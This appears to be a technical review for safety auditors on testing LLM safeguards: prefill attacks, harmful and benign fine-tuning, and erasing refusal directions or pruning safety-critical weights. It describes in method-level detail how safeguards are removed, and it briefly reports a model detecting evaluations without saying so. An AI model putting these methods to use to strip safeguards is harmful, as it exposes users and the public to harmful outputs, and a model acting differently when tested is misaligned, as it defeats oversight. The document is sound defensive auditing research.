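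Reasoning models write a chain of thought before their final answer, which gives them room to notice a bad start. The chain of thought also gives the tester a second place to put a prefill. gpt-oss-120b resisted prefills in its reasoning fairly well, answering 25% of the requests, but Struppek and colleagues found other prefills that got harmful answers to at least 99% of them.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, gave several models the first 200 words of an unsafe model's reasoning and let them continue. The share of safe final answers fell from 95.2% to 76.7% for Qwen3-4B-Thinking and from 72.2% to 35.1% for a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The unsafe model's share rose from 14.0% to 51.1% when it continued from the larger model's safer reasoning.

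They then used reinforcement learning to teach recovery. For half of the safety prompts, they started the model off with flawed reasoning, which was unsafe for harmful requests and overcautious for harmless ones. The reward depended only on the final answer, so the model had to abandon the flawed reasoning to earn it. This trains the model on bad openings, which ordinary RLHF rarely produces. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the share of safe answers after unsafe reasoning rose from 45.1% to 98.7%. Reinforcement learning on the same prompts without the flawed openings raised it to only 79.2%. That training also lowered the model's helpfulness score on harmless requests that sound dangerous from 90.4 to 78.0, whereas the score after recovery training was 91.9.

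Prefilling safe reasoning worked worse than using no prefill, presumably because the model could earn the reward just by following it. The model also became less safe when every harmful training prompt came with flawed reasoning than when only some did, because it no longer learned to begin well by itself.

Scoring only the final answer, as Peng and colleagues did, can miss harmful material in a model's reasoning. Struppek and colleagues found that successful prefills of several reasoning models produced harmful material almost entirely within the reasoning, often followed by a polite refusal. Users who can read the reasoning, as anyone running an open-weight model can, still get that material. An auditor should score the reasoning and the answer separately, and count harm in either if users can see both.

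### When the weights change

A prefill test measures how one fixed set of weights responds to different text. Fine-tuning produces new weights, which may respond quite differently. Passing the test is therefore no evidence that the safeguards will survive tampering.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Its harmful-response rate on ordinary requests rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The loss for each token is $-\ln\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, which is largest where the model gives the training text the lowest probability. For a model that nearly always opens with a refusal, that is the start of a harmful answer. The gradients and the resulting changes in the model's predictions were largest on these first tokens, on which most of the model's safety depends.

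Training a model to recover after it starts a harmful answer gives only partial protection. After a full run of the same harmful training, the original model gave harmful answers to 88.9% of requests, compared with 55.2% for the version trained to recover from up to 100 tokens. Before the harmful training, that version had given harmful answers to only 4.5% of requests after a 40-token prefill. Even harmless training can undo this protection. Zhang and colleagues found that 50 steps of harmless training cut a recovery-trained Gemma-2's refusal rate after 100-token prefills from 90% to 10%.

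Qi and colleagues also tried protecting the first tokens during fine-tuning. They replaced the usual loss with

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\sum_t\frac{2}{\beta_t}\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{tuned}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{tuned}}$ is the safety-tuned model it started from, and $\beta_t$ sets how firmly the loss holds position $t$ in place. As training makes a token more likely than it was originally, that token's influence on the weights shrinks. Once the token has become ten times as likely, its influence is 2% of the normal amount if $\beta_t$ is 2, and 89% if $\beta_t$ is 0.1. The team used 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

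With this loss, the same harmful training raised Llama-2's harmful rate only to 4.6%, and Gemma's to 1.9% instead of 81.6%. Customers could still teach the models new tasks, though less well: Llama-2's accuracy on school mathematics after training was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% under the usual loss. Constraining every token strongly was slightly safer but left accuracy at 2.1%, and constraining every token weakly let the harmful rate rise to 86.2%. The method also needed training steps that grew gradually at the start. Without them, the harmful rate reached 29.1%.

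The constraint preserves shallow safety without deepening it. It suits a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, because the company chooses the loss and the customer supplies only data. An auditor of such a service should run the harmful training through it and then repeat the prefill test on the resulting model, since the loss barely restrains changes after the fifth token. The constraint does not protect released or stolen weights, because whoever holds them can train with the usual loss.

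## Testing whether safety depends on a few weights or one internal direction

Anyone who holds a model's weights can disable parts of it instead of retraining it. If refusal depends on one small part, disabling that part removes the safeguard without any harmful training examples. Safety is localised when a small share of the weights, or one direction in the residual stream, is necessary for refusal but matters little for anything else. Researchers have found such parts in many open-weight chat models, but they disagree about whether protecting those parts would protect the model and whether safety has a distinct location in the model.

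### What the auditor measures

The auditor compares the intact model $M$ with copies in which some part $R$ no longer works, written $M_{-R}$. The aim is to estimate the size of the smallest part whose loss removes the safeguards but leaves a useful model:

$$s^*=\min_R\left\{\frac{|R|}{|M|}\;:\;H(M_{-R})\ge h\ \text{ and }\ U(M_{-R})\ge 0.9\,U(M)\right\}$$

Here $|R|/|M|$ is the share of the weights disabled, $H$ is the mean StrongREJECT score, $h$ is the score the parties have agreed to treat as failure, and $U$ is general ability. The factor 0.9 limits the relative loss of general ability to 10%.

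Nobody can try every possible part, so a search gives only an upper bound on $s^*$. If an auditor finds a suitable part containing 2% of the weights, $s^*$ is at most 2%. A failed search doesn't show that $s^*$ is large, because the auditor may have searched badly.

The test also needs a control in which the auditor disables a random part of the same size. Suppose disabling a chosen 2% of the weights raises the StrongREJECT score from 0.03 to 0.70. If disabling a random 2% raises it only to 0.04, safety depends on the chosen part. If disabling a random 2% raises it to 0.60, the whole model is fragile, and the chosen part matters little more than any other.

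### A small share of the weights

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) investigated whether fine-tuning breaks safeguards so easily because they depend on a small share of a model's weights. They looked for weights in two Llama-2 chat models that are necessary for refusal but not for ordinary tasks. Removing less than 3% of the 7-billion-parameter model's weights raised the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse from zero to over 90%. Its average accuracy on six standard tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the intact model.

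That loss of accuracy is larger than it looks, because guessing would score about 37.5% (three of the six tests offer two answers and the other three usually offer four). A model that falls from 58% to 50% has lost nearly 40% of its advantage over guessing. It would also miss a utility floor set at 90% of its original score, or 52.2%. The team also counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, so incoherent text could count as harmful.

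Their other result is stronger evidence. They changed each weight matrix in fewer than 100 of its 4,096 independent dimensions, instead of removing individual weights. One such change left accuracy at 58% but raised the failure rate to 71% on plain requests and 97% on requests with adversarial text added.

When Wei and colleagues removed the weights most important to safety without sparing those that other tasks need, accuracy fell to about 35%, which is no better than guessing. Much of what refusal relies on is therefore also used for other tasks, and the 3% includes only the safety weights that the model can lose and still be useful.

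### One direction in many models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested whether refusal works in a similarly simple way across 13 open-weight chat models from different developers, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found one direction in the residual stream that affected refusal. Erasing it made the models comply with many harmful requests they had refused. Strengthening it made them refuse harmless requests, and one model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction therefore has a causal role in refusal.

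Arditi and colleagues estimated that erasing the direction from a 70-billion-parameter model would cost less than $5 in computing. Erasing it did little other damage. In the largest model of each family, scores on three tests of knowledge, science questions and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues note that this test covers conspiracies and stereotypes, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss.

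For the three Llama-2 models, the result depended heavily on the system prompt, the instructions that a developer places before a conversation. With Llama-2's default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines, the models gave harmful answers to between 4% and 23% of requests after the team erased the direction. Without it, they did so for 61% to 80% of requests. For three Qwen models, the range was 75% to 84% with or without a system prompt. Anyone running an open-weight model can leave out the system prompt, so an auditor of released weights should test without it.

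Arditi and colleagues did not test leading proprietary models, and there is still little public evidence on these. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a preliminary experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answered 129 two-choice questions perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when each question came with a statement of harmful intent. Counteracting a single internal feature associated with refusal raised accuracy to 93%. The experiment covers one narrow task in one model, but it suggests that dependence on a single internal direction is not confined to open-weight models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) applies Arditi and colleagues' approach to two newer open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B.

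### Several directions, and recognising harm without refusing

Later work found more than one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 categories of refusal, including those made for safety, because the model lacks an ability, or because the request is unclear. Each category had its own direction, and the safety-related directions were closest together. But pushing a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of features that all the categories share, with other features shaping the style of each refusal. Erasing a direction also left some refusal components in place, so an auditor should report results by topic as well as on average.

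*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reviews work by Wollschläger and colleagues that found families of directions, each able to control refusal. Having several such directions doesn't necessarily make a model more robust. If a model has five, an attacker has to remove all of them when each can produce a refusal alone, but only one when refusal requires all five. The number of directions doesn't distinguish these cases, so the auditor has to compare the effect of removing one with the effect of removing several.

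*Minionese* also describes a finding by Zhao and colleagues that recognising harm and refusing are separate mechanisms. A jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. This fits Zhang and colleagues' prefill experiments, in which models continued harmful answers that a probe could still flag. It also fits a result from Wei and colleagues, who could use any of more than half of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama-2-7B-chat to distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy. Removing the heads that did this best disabled refusal less effectively than removing weights chosen for their effect on safety alone. A developer who shows that harm is easy to detect inside a model has therefore not shown that the model will refuse.

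### Whether freezing the critical parts protects them

If safety depends on a few components, a developer might be able to preserve it by freezing them during later fine-tuning. Li and Kim (2024) report some success with this approach in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*. They hypothesize that safety training teaches a capable but unsafe model to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, and gives it a few standard ways to refuse. Because this task is simple, it should need few components.

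They sorted neurons and similar units into those that mainly serve safety, those that mainly serve general ability, "complex" units that serve both, and redundant ones. Removing the safety-critical units from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 1.4% of the total, raised the harmful-response rate from 15.5% to 86.5% and lowered average accuracy from 61.2% to 57.6%, which is within the 10% limit on accuracy loss. This result, from a newer model, supports Wei and colleagues' finding. It shows that refusal needs these units, but not that they are enough to produce it.

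The two papers seem to contradict each other on freezing weights. Both fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and tested it on harmful requests from the AdvBench collection by checking its responses for refusal phrases.

| | Wei and colleagues | Li and Kim |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful-response rate after fine-tuning, nothing frozen | 94% | 5.3% |
| Share of the model frozen in the most protective version | 67% of weights | About 72% of units |
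| Harmful-response rate after fine-tuning with that share frozen | 89% | 2.1% |

The first row largely explains the disagreement. Fine-tuning did far more damage in Wei and colleagues' experiment, probably because the training settings differed, so freezing had much more damage to prevent. When they trained on only 10 examples, freezing the same share cut the rate from 53% to 23%. Li and Kim's results for Llama-3 fit this pattern. Fine-tuning on another ordinary dataset raised its rate to 61%, and freezing reduced this only to 41%, although they froze weights in just the first 12 of the model's 32 layers. Freezing seems to limit damage only when the damage is mild. Wei and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can build new routes around the frozen parts.

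Li and Kim's main results also don't show that freezing a small set is enough. They always froze some complex units as well, and the 72% in the table includes all of them. When they froze only the most important 6% of complex units alongside the safety-critical ones, Llama-2's harmful-response rate on another set of requests rose from 0.3% to 7.2%, compared with 16.1% when nothing was frozen. Freezing these units substantially reduced the loss of safety but did not prevent it.

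To check that their method did not preserve safety merely by changing less of the model, Li and Kim tested LoRA, which trains far fewer values than ordinary fine-tuning but damaged safety more. A more direct control would be to freeze an equal number of randomly chosen units, and an auditor should ask for this. Results from other groups are mixed. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) cites one study in which freezing safety-related parameters failed to ensure safety and another in which freezing a few "safety layers" worked.

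### Whether safety has a subspace of its own

In their own experiments, Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a safety subspace, a more demanding idea than localised refusal, in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. A subspace is a set of directions and all their combinations. A safety subspace would have to contain most of the weight changes that affect safety and hardly any of the changes that teach unrelated tasks.

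The researchers first identified the directions in which alignment training had changed the weights most. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each change that lay along those directions. This preserved more of the effects of both kinds of training than keeping the part along random directions did, whereas directions specific to safety should have preserved only the effects of the harmful training. When the researchers trained models on a mixture of mathematics and harmful answers and removed the part of the change along these directions, harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together.

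The top alignment directions mattered for learning in general, but in Llama-2-7B they seem to have mattered more for undoing safety. Full harmful training raised the model's average harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41 on a scale from 1 to 5. Keeping the top half of the alignment directions preserved 52% of that increase, while keeping a random half preserved 21%. Full training on mathematics raised accuracy from 20% to 30%. Keeping the top half preserved about 60% of that gain, compared with about 50% for a random half.

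The team then measured directly how far two sets of directions overlap:

$$O=\frac{\lVert Q_A^{\top}Q_B\rVert_F^2}{\min(k_A,k_B)}$$

The columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces, which have $k_A$ and $k_B$ dimensions. The numerator is the sum of the squared dot products between the two sets of vectors. $O$ is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 if they are the same. If safety has its own subspace, the changes from alignment training and harmful training should overlap strongly, since one strengthens safety and the other weakens it along the same directions. But the changes from harmful training overlapped most with those from mathematics training. Harmful prompts also did not produce a distinctive subspace of internal activity.

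This measure of overlap can easily miss a single refusal direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random subspaces of 100 dimensions each overlap by about 100/4,096, or 0.024. If they share exactly one direction and are otherwise perpendicular, their overlap is 1/100, or 0.01, which is less than chance, even though the shared direction could control every refusal. Ponkshe and colleagues also measured activity at the last token the model generated, whereas Arditi and colleagues measured it at the end of the prompt, just before the answer begins.

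| Study | Models | What would count as localised | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Llama-2 chat, 7B and 13B | A few weights that refusal needs and other tasks don't | Under 3% of weights |
| Arditi and colleagues | 13 chat models, 1.8B to 72B | One direction that can switch refusal off or on | One in every model |
| Li and Kim | Mainly Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B chat models | A few units that mainly serve safety | 1.3% to 1.4% of units |
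| Ponkshe and colleagues | Five Llama and Qwen models, 1B to 7B | Directions that hold safety-related changes and little else | None |

These findings are compatible because refusal can depend on one direction even if the knowledge and judgement behind it are spread through the model. *EvalSafetyGap* similarly accepts that some refusal behaviour is modular, but does not accept that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end. An attacker can easily remove one direction, but there may be no separate safety subspace for developers to protect during fine-tuning.

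### Why spreading refusal out is not enough

If a test finds that a model's safety depends on a few weights or one internal direction, that part is a single point of failure. For an open-weight model, this finding refutes any claim that its safety withstands changes to its internals. Failing to find such a part is much weaker evidence that the safety is robust, because the developer may have trained the model so that known methods find nothing while another method would succeed. Wei and colleagues propose making models safer by making safety-critical regions harder to isolate, but they did not test this.

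Safety can fail even when it is spread throughout a model. In Nguyen and colleagues' Gemma model, it often failed against adversarial wording, and brief retraining partly undid DPO's widely distributed suppression of toxic text. Spreading a safeguard out makes it harder to remove by targeting one part of the model, but retraining can change all the weights at once, and an adversarial prompt doesn't need to change any.

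A single point of failure gives the auditor a reason to look for prompts that have the same effect as disabling it, though it doesn't refute a claim that covers only prompts. Arditi and colleagues found that adding one adversarial string to harmful requests suppressed the refusal direction in a small Qwen model almost to the level seen with harmless requests, while random strings of the same length did not.

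### Interpretability results as audit evidence

Studying a model's internals is most useful to an auditor for choosing tests. If refusal depends on one direction, the auditor should test how the model behaves with that direction removed. If the model internally represents a request as harmful but doesn't refuse it, the auditor should spend more of the budget on testing prefills and disguised requests. A diagram of the supposed mechanism can't replace these tests, because it may leave out other routes to the same behaviour.

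The researchers who build such tools are cautious about them. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully explaining neural networks to safety work that can produce results within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic now uses production monitors built on tools that translate internal activity into text, but the team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier.

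An auditor should be careful with one of these translation tools because its descriptions can be fluent but wrong. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an internal state in words and another to reconstruct the state from the description. The training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward descriptions that are faithful to what the state means, although the descriptions did become more informative during training. When the team used the tool in auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, they used independent methods to check the findings they present.

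That audit also found cases where Claude's internal activity indicated that it had detected an evaluation, although its output did not mention this. A low rate of harmful responses in such cases may not carry over to ordinary use, so an auditor who sees this pattern should repeat the behavioural tests in settings that look less like tests.

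## Testing whether harmless further training erodes safety

Most people who fine-tune a model don't want to weaken its safeguards. A bank that trains a model on loan decisions, or a clinic that trains one on patients' questions, has little reason to check whether the model still refuses to help with a crime. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, think most well-meaning developers probably don't know they are deploying a less safe model. Other companies download models that strangers have already fine-tuned and, as *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) notes, may not repeat the original safety training.

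Developers typically assess a model's safety only before further training. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 models, including widely used medical and legal ones, to see whether those assessments still held afterwards. Harmless fine-tuning caused large changes in measured safety, and a model often improved on one test while getting worse on another.

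Qi, Zeng and colleagues first reported the problem in 2023, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* They fine-tuned a leading model of the time on a standard set of instructions with no harmful examples, and it complied with more harmful requests afterwards. They suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training, or that learning to be helpful might work against refusing. More recent studies have looked inside models to find out what changes.

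### A hundred harmless examples

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the largest effects. The researchers made two safer versions each of the chat models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, one with further safety training on 256 examples and the other on about 10,000. None of the four versions gave a harmful answer to any request in HEx-PHI, a set of harmful instructions. The researchers then fine-tuned all the weights of each version on 100 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. Harmful-response rates rose to between 60% and 86%. The highest, 85.7%, was for the Llama version trained on 256 safety examples. A Llama model given its extra safety training through DPO went from 0% to 67%.

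General ability fell less than safety, but the drop in Llama was still large. The Llama model that reached 85.7% fell from 66.5% to 52.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Guessing scores 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing, and it would miss a utility floor set at 90% of its original score. The Qwen results are better evidence that safety can fail without a large loss of general ability. The version with 256 safety examples lost only 3 points on MMLU, while its harmful-response rate rose from 0% to 72%.

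Earlier researchers had attributed the loss of safety to a minority of harmless examples whose gradients conflict with safety, meaning that training on them moves the weights in much the same direction as harmful training would. To test this, Guo and colleagues used two published methods to pick the 100 Alpaca examples with the least conflict. After training on these, Llama gave harmful responses 53% to 71% of the time, compared with 63% to 83% after training on random examples. The low-conflict examples did less damage in five of the six comparisons. Guo and colleagues say that high-conflict examples did comparable damage, but give no figures for them. Conflict therefore seems to worsen the damage but isn't necessary for it, so a company can't rely on screening its data this way.

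### Recognising harm without refusing

Guo and colleagues think a fine-tuned model still detects a harmful request, but its last layers no longer turn that detection into a refusal, which they call a failure of routing. To look for this failure, they applied Llama's final matrix to the residual stream after each layer, which shows the words the model would be most likely to produce if it stopped there. After harmless fine-tuning, the score for refusal words still rose through the layers, but the score for words that begin a compliant answer rose earlier and higher.

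They also measured how sensitive refusal is to small changes in the weights. For one block of weights, let $g_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal to request $i$. The empirical Fisher matrix is

$$\hat F=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\,g_i^{\top}$$

Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda$, is the block's sharpness, which estimates curvature in the most sensitive direction. Moving the weights a small distance $\alpha$ in that direction should change the model's refusals by a KL divergence of roughly $\tfrac12\lambda\alpha^2$, so if $\lambda$ rises elevenfold, the same step should cause eleven times the divergence. After training on the 100 examples, sharpness for safety rose 11.2-fold in the last layer's MLP output matrix, which holds the value vectors. Sharpness for science questions, measured on a model trained for those, rose only 1.2-fold.

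This rise may partly result from the lost refusals. The team computed the gradients from fixed refusal texts, and a text's gradient tends to grow as the model assigns the text a lower probability. The gradient with respect to a token's own score is one minus the token's probability, so if that probability falls from 99% to 90%, the gradient becomes ten times as large and its square a hundred times as large. This effect doesn't easily explain why sharpness kept falling in the middle layers, so the location of the rise is more informative than its size.

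The activation patching experiment can't show in which layer the problem arose. Copying the last layer's output from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, at the position where the answer begins, restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal words. But only a normalisation step and the final matrix come after that layer, so replacing its output almost guarantees a high figure.

Safety was also easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought the harmful-response rate back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after 5,000. Starting each answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the worst Llama model's rate from 85.7% to 34.9% without any training. Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's internal representation of harm survived. However, Qi and colleagues' work on the first words of answers found that starting answers with refusal phrases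 also makes base models safe, even though they have had no safety training.

The best evidence that models still distinguish harmful from harmless requests after harmless fine-tuning comes from Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They trained linear probes to separate the two kinds of request using the internal activations of eight chat models, then applied the probes, without retraining them, to 138 versions of those models that had been fine-tuned on harmless data. At the last token of the request, the probes ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one at least 99.8% of the time in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

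The change appeared a few tokens later, at the last token before the answer begins. There, the gap between the probe's scores for harmful and harmless requests, relative to the spread of those scores, shrank to a median of 38% of its original size in versions whose rate of harmful compliance had risen by at least 10 points, compared with 87% in the others. Scores moved furthest towards the harmless side for the requests that a model went on to answer.

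These results support the idea that models keep recognising harm but contradict the view that the damage is confined to the last layers. In five of the eight models, the change was visible by the middle layers. Cao and colleagues also did 120 runs in which they applied LoRA only to the attention weights, leaving the MLP weights unchanged, and refusal still weakened in 66 of them. Changes to the last MLP weights are therefore not necessary for the damage. Continued recognition of harm does not show that safety training survived, since base models also represent harmfulness internally. The probes were also less reliable on requests from sources they had not been trained on, where they kept a median of 84% of their separation, measured at the end of the request.

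### The fourth-power law

Training a model on a harmless, unrelated task can erode its safety. This is unexpected because safety seems to depend on relatively few directions in the space of the model's billions of weights, and unrelated training should move the weights almost perpendicular to those directions. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical explanation. They argue that training may start out perpendicular to the sensitive directions but then curve towards them.

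Their proof assumes that the model starts with exactly the desired safety behaviour and that its sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions. The gradient $g$ of the new task must be almost perpendicular to these at first, and must turn towards them as the weights change. The proof also treats training as a smooth path and covers only its early part. After training time $t$, which is roughly the number of steps times their size, the weights have moved by

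$$\theta(t)-\theta^*=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g+O(t^3)$$

The first term has almost no effect on safety, because it is perpendicular to the sensitive directions. The second describes the turn. Let $\gamma$ be the strength of the turn towards the sensitive directions, weighted by how sensitive they are. The weighted distance moved along them is then at least about $\gamma t^2/2$. Safety loss is half the square of this distance:

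$$\Delta u\;\gtrsim\;\frac12\left(\frac{\gamma t^2}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\gamma^2t^4}{8}$$

Doubling the training therefore multiplies the loss by $2^4$, or 16. The loss here is the fall in the average log-probability of the desired answers. Suppose it is 0.01 after 10 steps, which makes a typical desired answer 1% less likely. If the fourth-power law holds, the loss is 0.16 after 20 steps and 2.56 after 40, which makes the answer 15% and then 92% less likely. A tester who stopped at 10 steps would see almost nothing wrong. If the new task pushes directly on the sensitive directions from the start, the loss grows with the square of training time instead, so doubling the training multiplies it by four.

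The law gives only an approximate minimum for the loss, and a harmful-response rate can't keep growing sixteenfold. The argument also seems to have a gap. The theorem that converts distance into loss has an error term that can grow as $t^3$, which is larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is very small, so the theorems as stated don't establish the law at the very start of training.

The main experiments in Springer and colleagues' paper confirm that sensitivity is concentrated in a few directions, but they don't measure the exponent. They also test a score for how much a set of weight changes overlaps with those directions. The score separated most of the dangerous datasets from the safe ones for full fine-tuning but not for LoRA, so an auditor can't use it in place of a safety test.

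Results from Cao and colleagues suggest that any fourth-power phase is short. In the runs they tracked that ended with weakened refusal, harmful compliance typically rose 22 points over 200 steps, including 9 points in the first 25. The rise over 200 steps was thus about 2.4 times the rise over the first 25, whereas under a fourth-power law it would be 4,096 times. This isn't a direct test of the law, because compliance is not log-probability and the step size shrank during training. But it is a good reason to measure safety early and often rather than extrapolate from the law.

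The two explanations agree that refusal depends on a few sensitive directions and that ordinary training can disturb them. They differ on how the sensitivity behaves. Springer and colleagues describe a safety-trained model as sitting in a sharply curved region, and treat changes in that curvature as a minor correction. Guo and colleagues found that safety training flattened the curvature about a hundredfold in most layers, and that fine-tuning then raised it elevenfold in the last layer. If Springer and colleagues are right, chance alone doesn't explain why low-conflict examples did less damage, because direct overlap with the sensitive directions makes early damage worse. Their theory doesn't cover which layers matter or whether recognition survives, so it could be true even if the routing account is wrong.

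Springer and colleagues call the loss of safety "structurally inevitable" under certain conditions, but those conditions evidently don't always hold. In 54 of the 138 versions that Cao and colleagues tested, harmful compliance rose by less than 10 points or not at all.

### Designing the test

An auditor needs to test several datasets, because how much further training weakens safety depends heavily on the data and the model. Cao and colleagues found that training on Alpaca weakened refusal in all 21 LoRA runs on their seven main models. Training on school mathematics weakened it in only one model, OLMo-2-13B, and training on medical exam questions weakened it in none. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, trained four models with the same LoRA settings. Training on programming data cut Llama-3.2-3B's average refusal rate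 from 78% to 14% but hardly changed Qwen3-4B's.

Some of the training data should resemble what customers use. *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* reports that training on 5,000 real booking-support messages cut strong refusals from 43% to single digits, with the worst results when the messages still contained personal data. The test should also include other languages, because *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* found that compliance with unsafe requests quadrupled in some settings. For models that accept speech, the auditor should add recordings. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that training on harmless audio selected for its similarity to harmful content raised the jailbreak success rate from single digits to as much as 87%.

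The auditor should remove any refusals from the training data. If ten safety examples can repair a model, a few polite refusals in a customer-service dataset could hide the damage the rest of the data does.

A reasonable minimum is five datasets, each in sizes of 100, 1,000 and 5,000 examples, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning and three random seeds for each combination, for a total of 90 runs. The seeds matter because Cao and colleagues found differences of up to 26 points between runs that differed only in the seed. Even three seeds may be too few, because if one run in five breaks a model's safety, there is a 51% chance that none of the three will.

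The auditor should use training settings a customer would choose, usually those that perform best on the customer's task. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue for this because arbitrary settings make results hard to compare. They tracked four small models through five passes over the data. Safety generally got worse in the first pass or two and then improved, and by the end both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before. The auditor should therefore test several checkpoints as well as the final model.

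They also found that models trained to answer with a single letter or word did the same when asked for something dangerous, and that an automated judge rated many of these useless answers unsafe. These answers should get a StrongREJECT score near zero, but the auditor should still read a sample.

An auditor must use the same tests and judge before and after fine-tuning, because harmful-response rates from different judges are not interchangeable (*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, 2026). The choice of requests also affects the comparison. On HEx-PHI, Guo and colleagues' most heavily safety-trained Llama had a harmful-response rate of 60% after fine-tuning, while the ordinary chat model had a rate of 6% before it. On the StrongREJECT requests, the rates were 53% and 55%.

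General tests can also miss the harm most relevant to the customer. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. But it cited attributes such as sex or religion in 96% of its answers to adversarial lending questions, up from 67% before fine-tuning. An auditor would have to test the original model to know that the rate was already high.

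With 300 requests and a measured rate of 10%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 14%. This interval covers only the uncertainty from the choice of requests, so the auditor should report the spread across seeds separately. Each customer gets only one model, so a developer's claim should include limits on both the average harm and the share of runs in which harm rises by more than an agreed amount, say 5 percentage points.

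### Protecting and repairing safety

The simplest protection is to change the model less, as LoRA does. Adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM) trains all the weights but favours values where small changes have little effect on the loss. The table gives the harmful-response rates that Guo and colleagues measured after fine-tuning on 100 and then on 5,000 Alpaca examples.

| Model | All weights: 100 / 5,000 | LoRA: 100 / 5,000 | ASAM: 100 / 5,000 |
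|---|---|---|---|
| Llama chat | 75.4% / 71.2% | 2.4% / 44.8% | 63.3% / 68.5% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 85.7% / 74.8% | 24.5% / 58.8% | 77.6% / 67.3% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 59.6% / 67.6% | 11.0% / 31.2% | 42.1% / 49.4% |
| Qwen chat | 63.6% / 57.9% | 4.5% / 9.1% | 32.7% / 60.3% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 72.4% / 69.4% | 0.1% / 21.2% | 18.7% / 52.1% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 67.5% / 57.6% | 2.5% / 16.7% | 24.5% / 34.2% |

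LoRA worked well at 100 examples and much less well at 5,000. ASAM helped Qwen at first but did little for Llama. The figures for full fine-tuning of Llama on 5,000 examples are a poor guide to ordinary use, because those models scored only 28% to 31% on MMLU, barely better than guessing. The LoRA figures are more worrying because the Llama model that reached 58.8% kept 97% of its MMLU score. A customer would have a useful model and no obvious sign that anything was wrong.

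Li and Kim's experiments showed that LoRA isn't always safer than full fine-tuning. When Springer and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 100 mathematics problems, its harmfulness score, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.24 to 3.63 with LoRA and to 3.42 with full fine-tuning.

Repairing a model after fine-tuning looks more promising, though the repaired model needs its own tests. The repairs by Guo and colleagues mostly preserved general ability, but one lowered a Llama model's score on a reading test by 11 points. Multiple-choice tests also can't show whether a repaired model has started refusing harmless requests.

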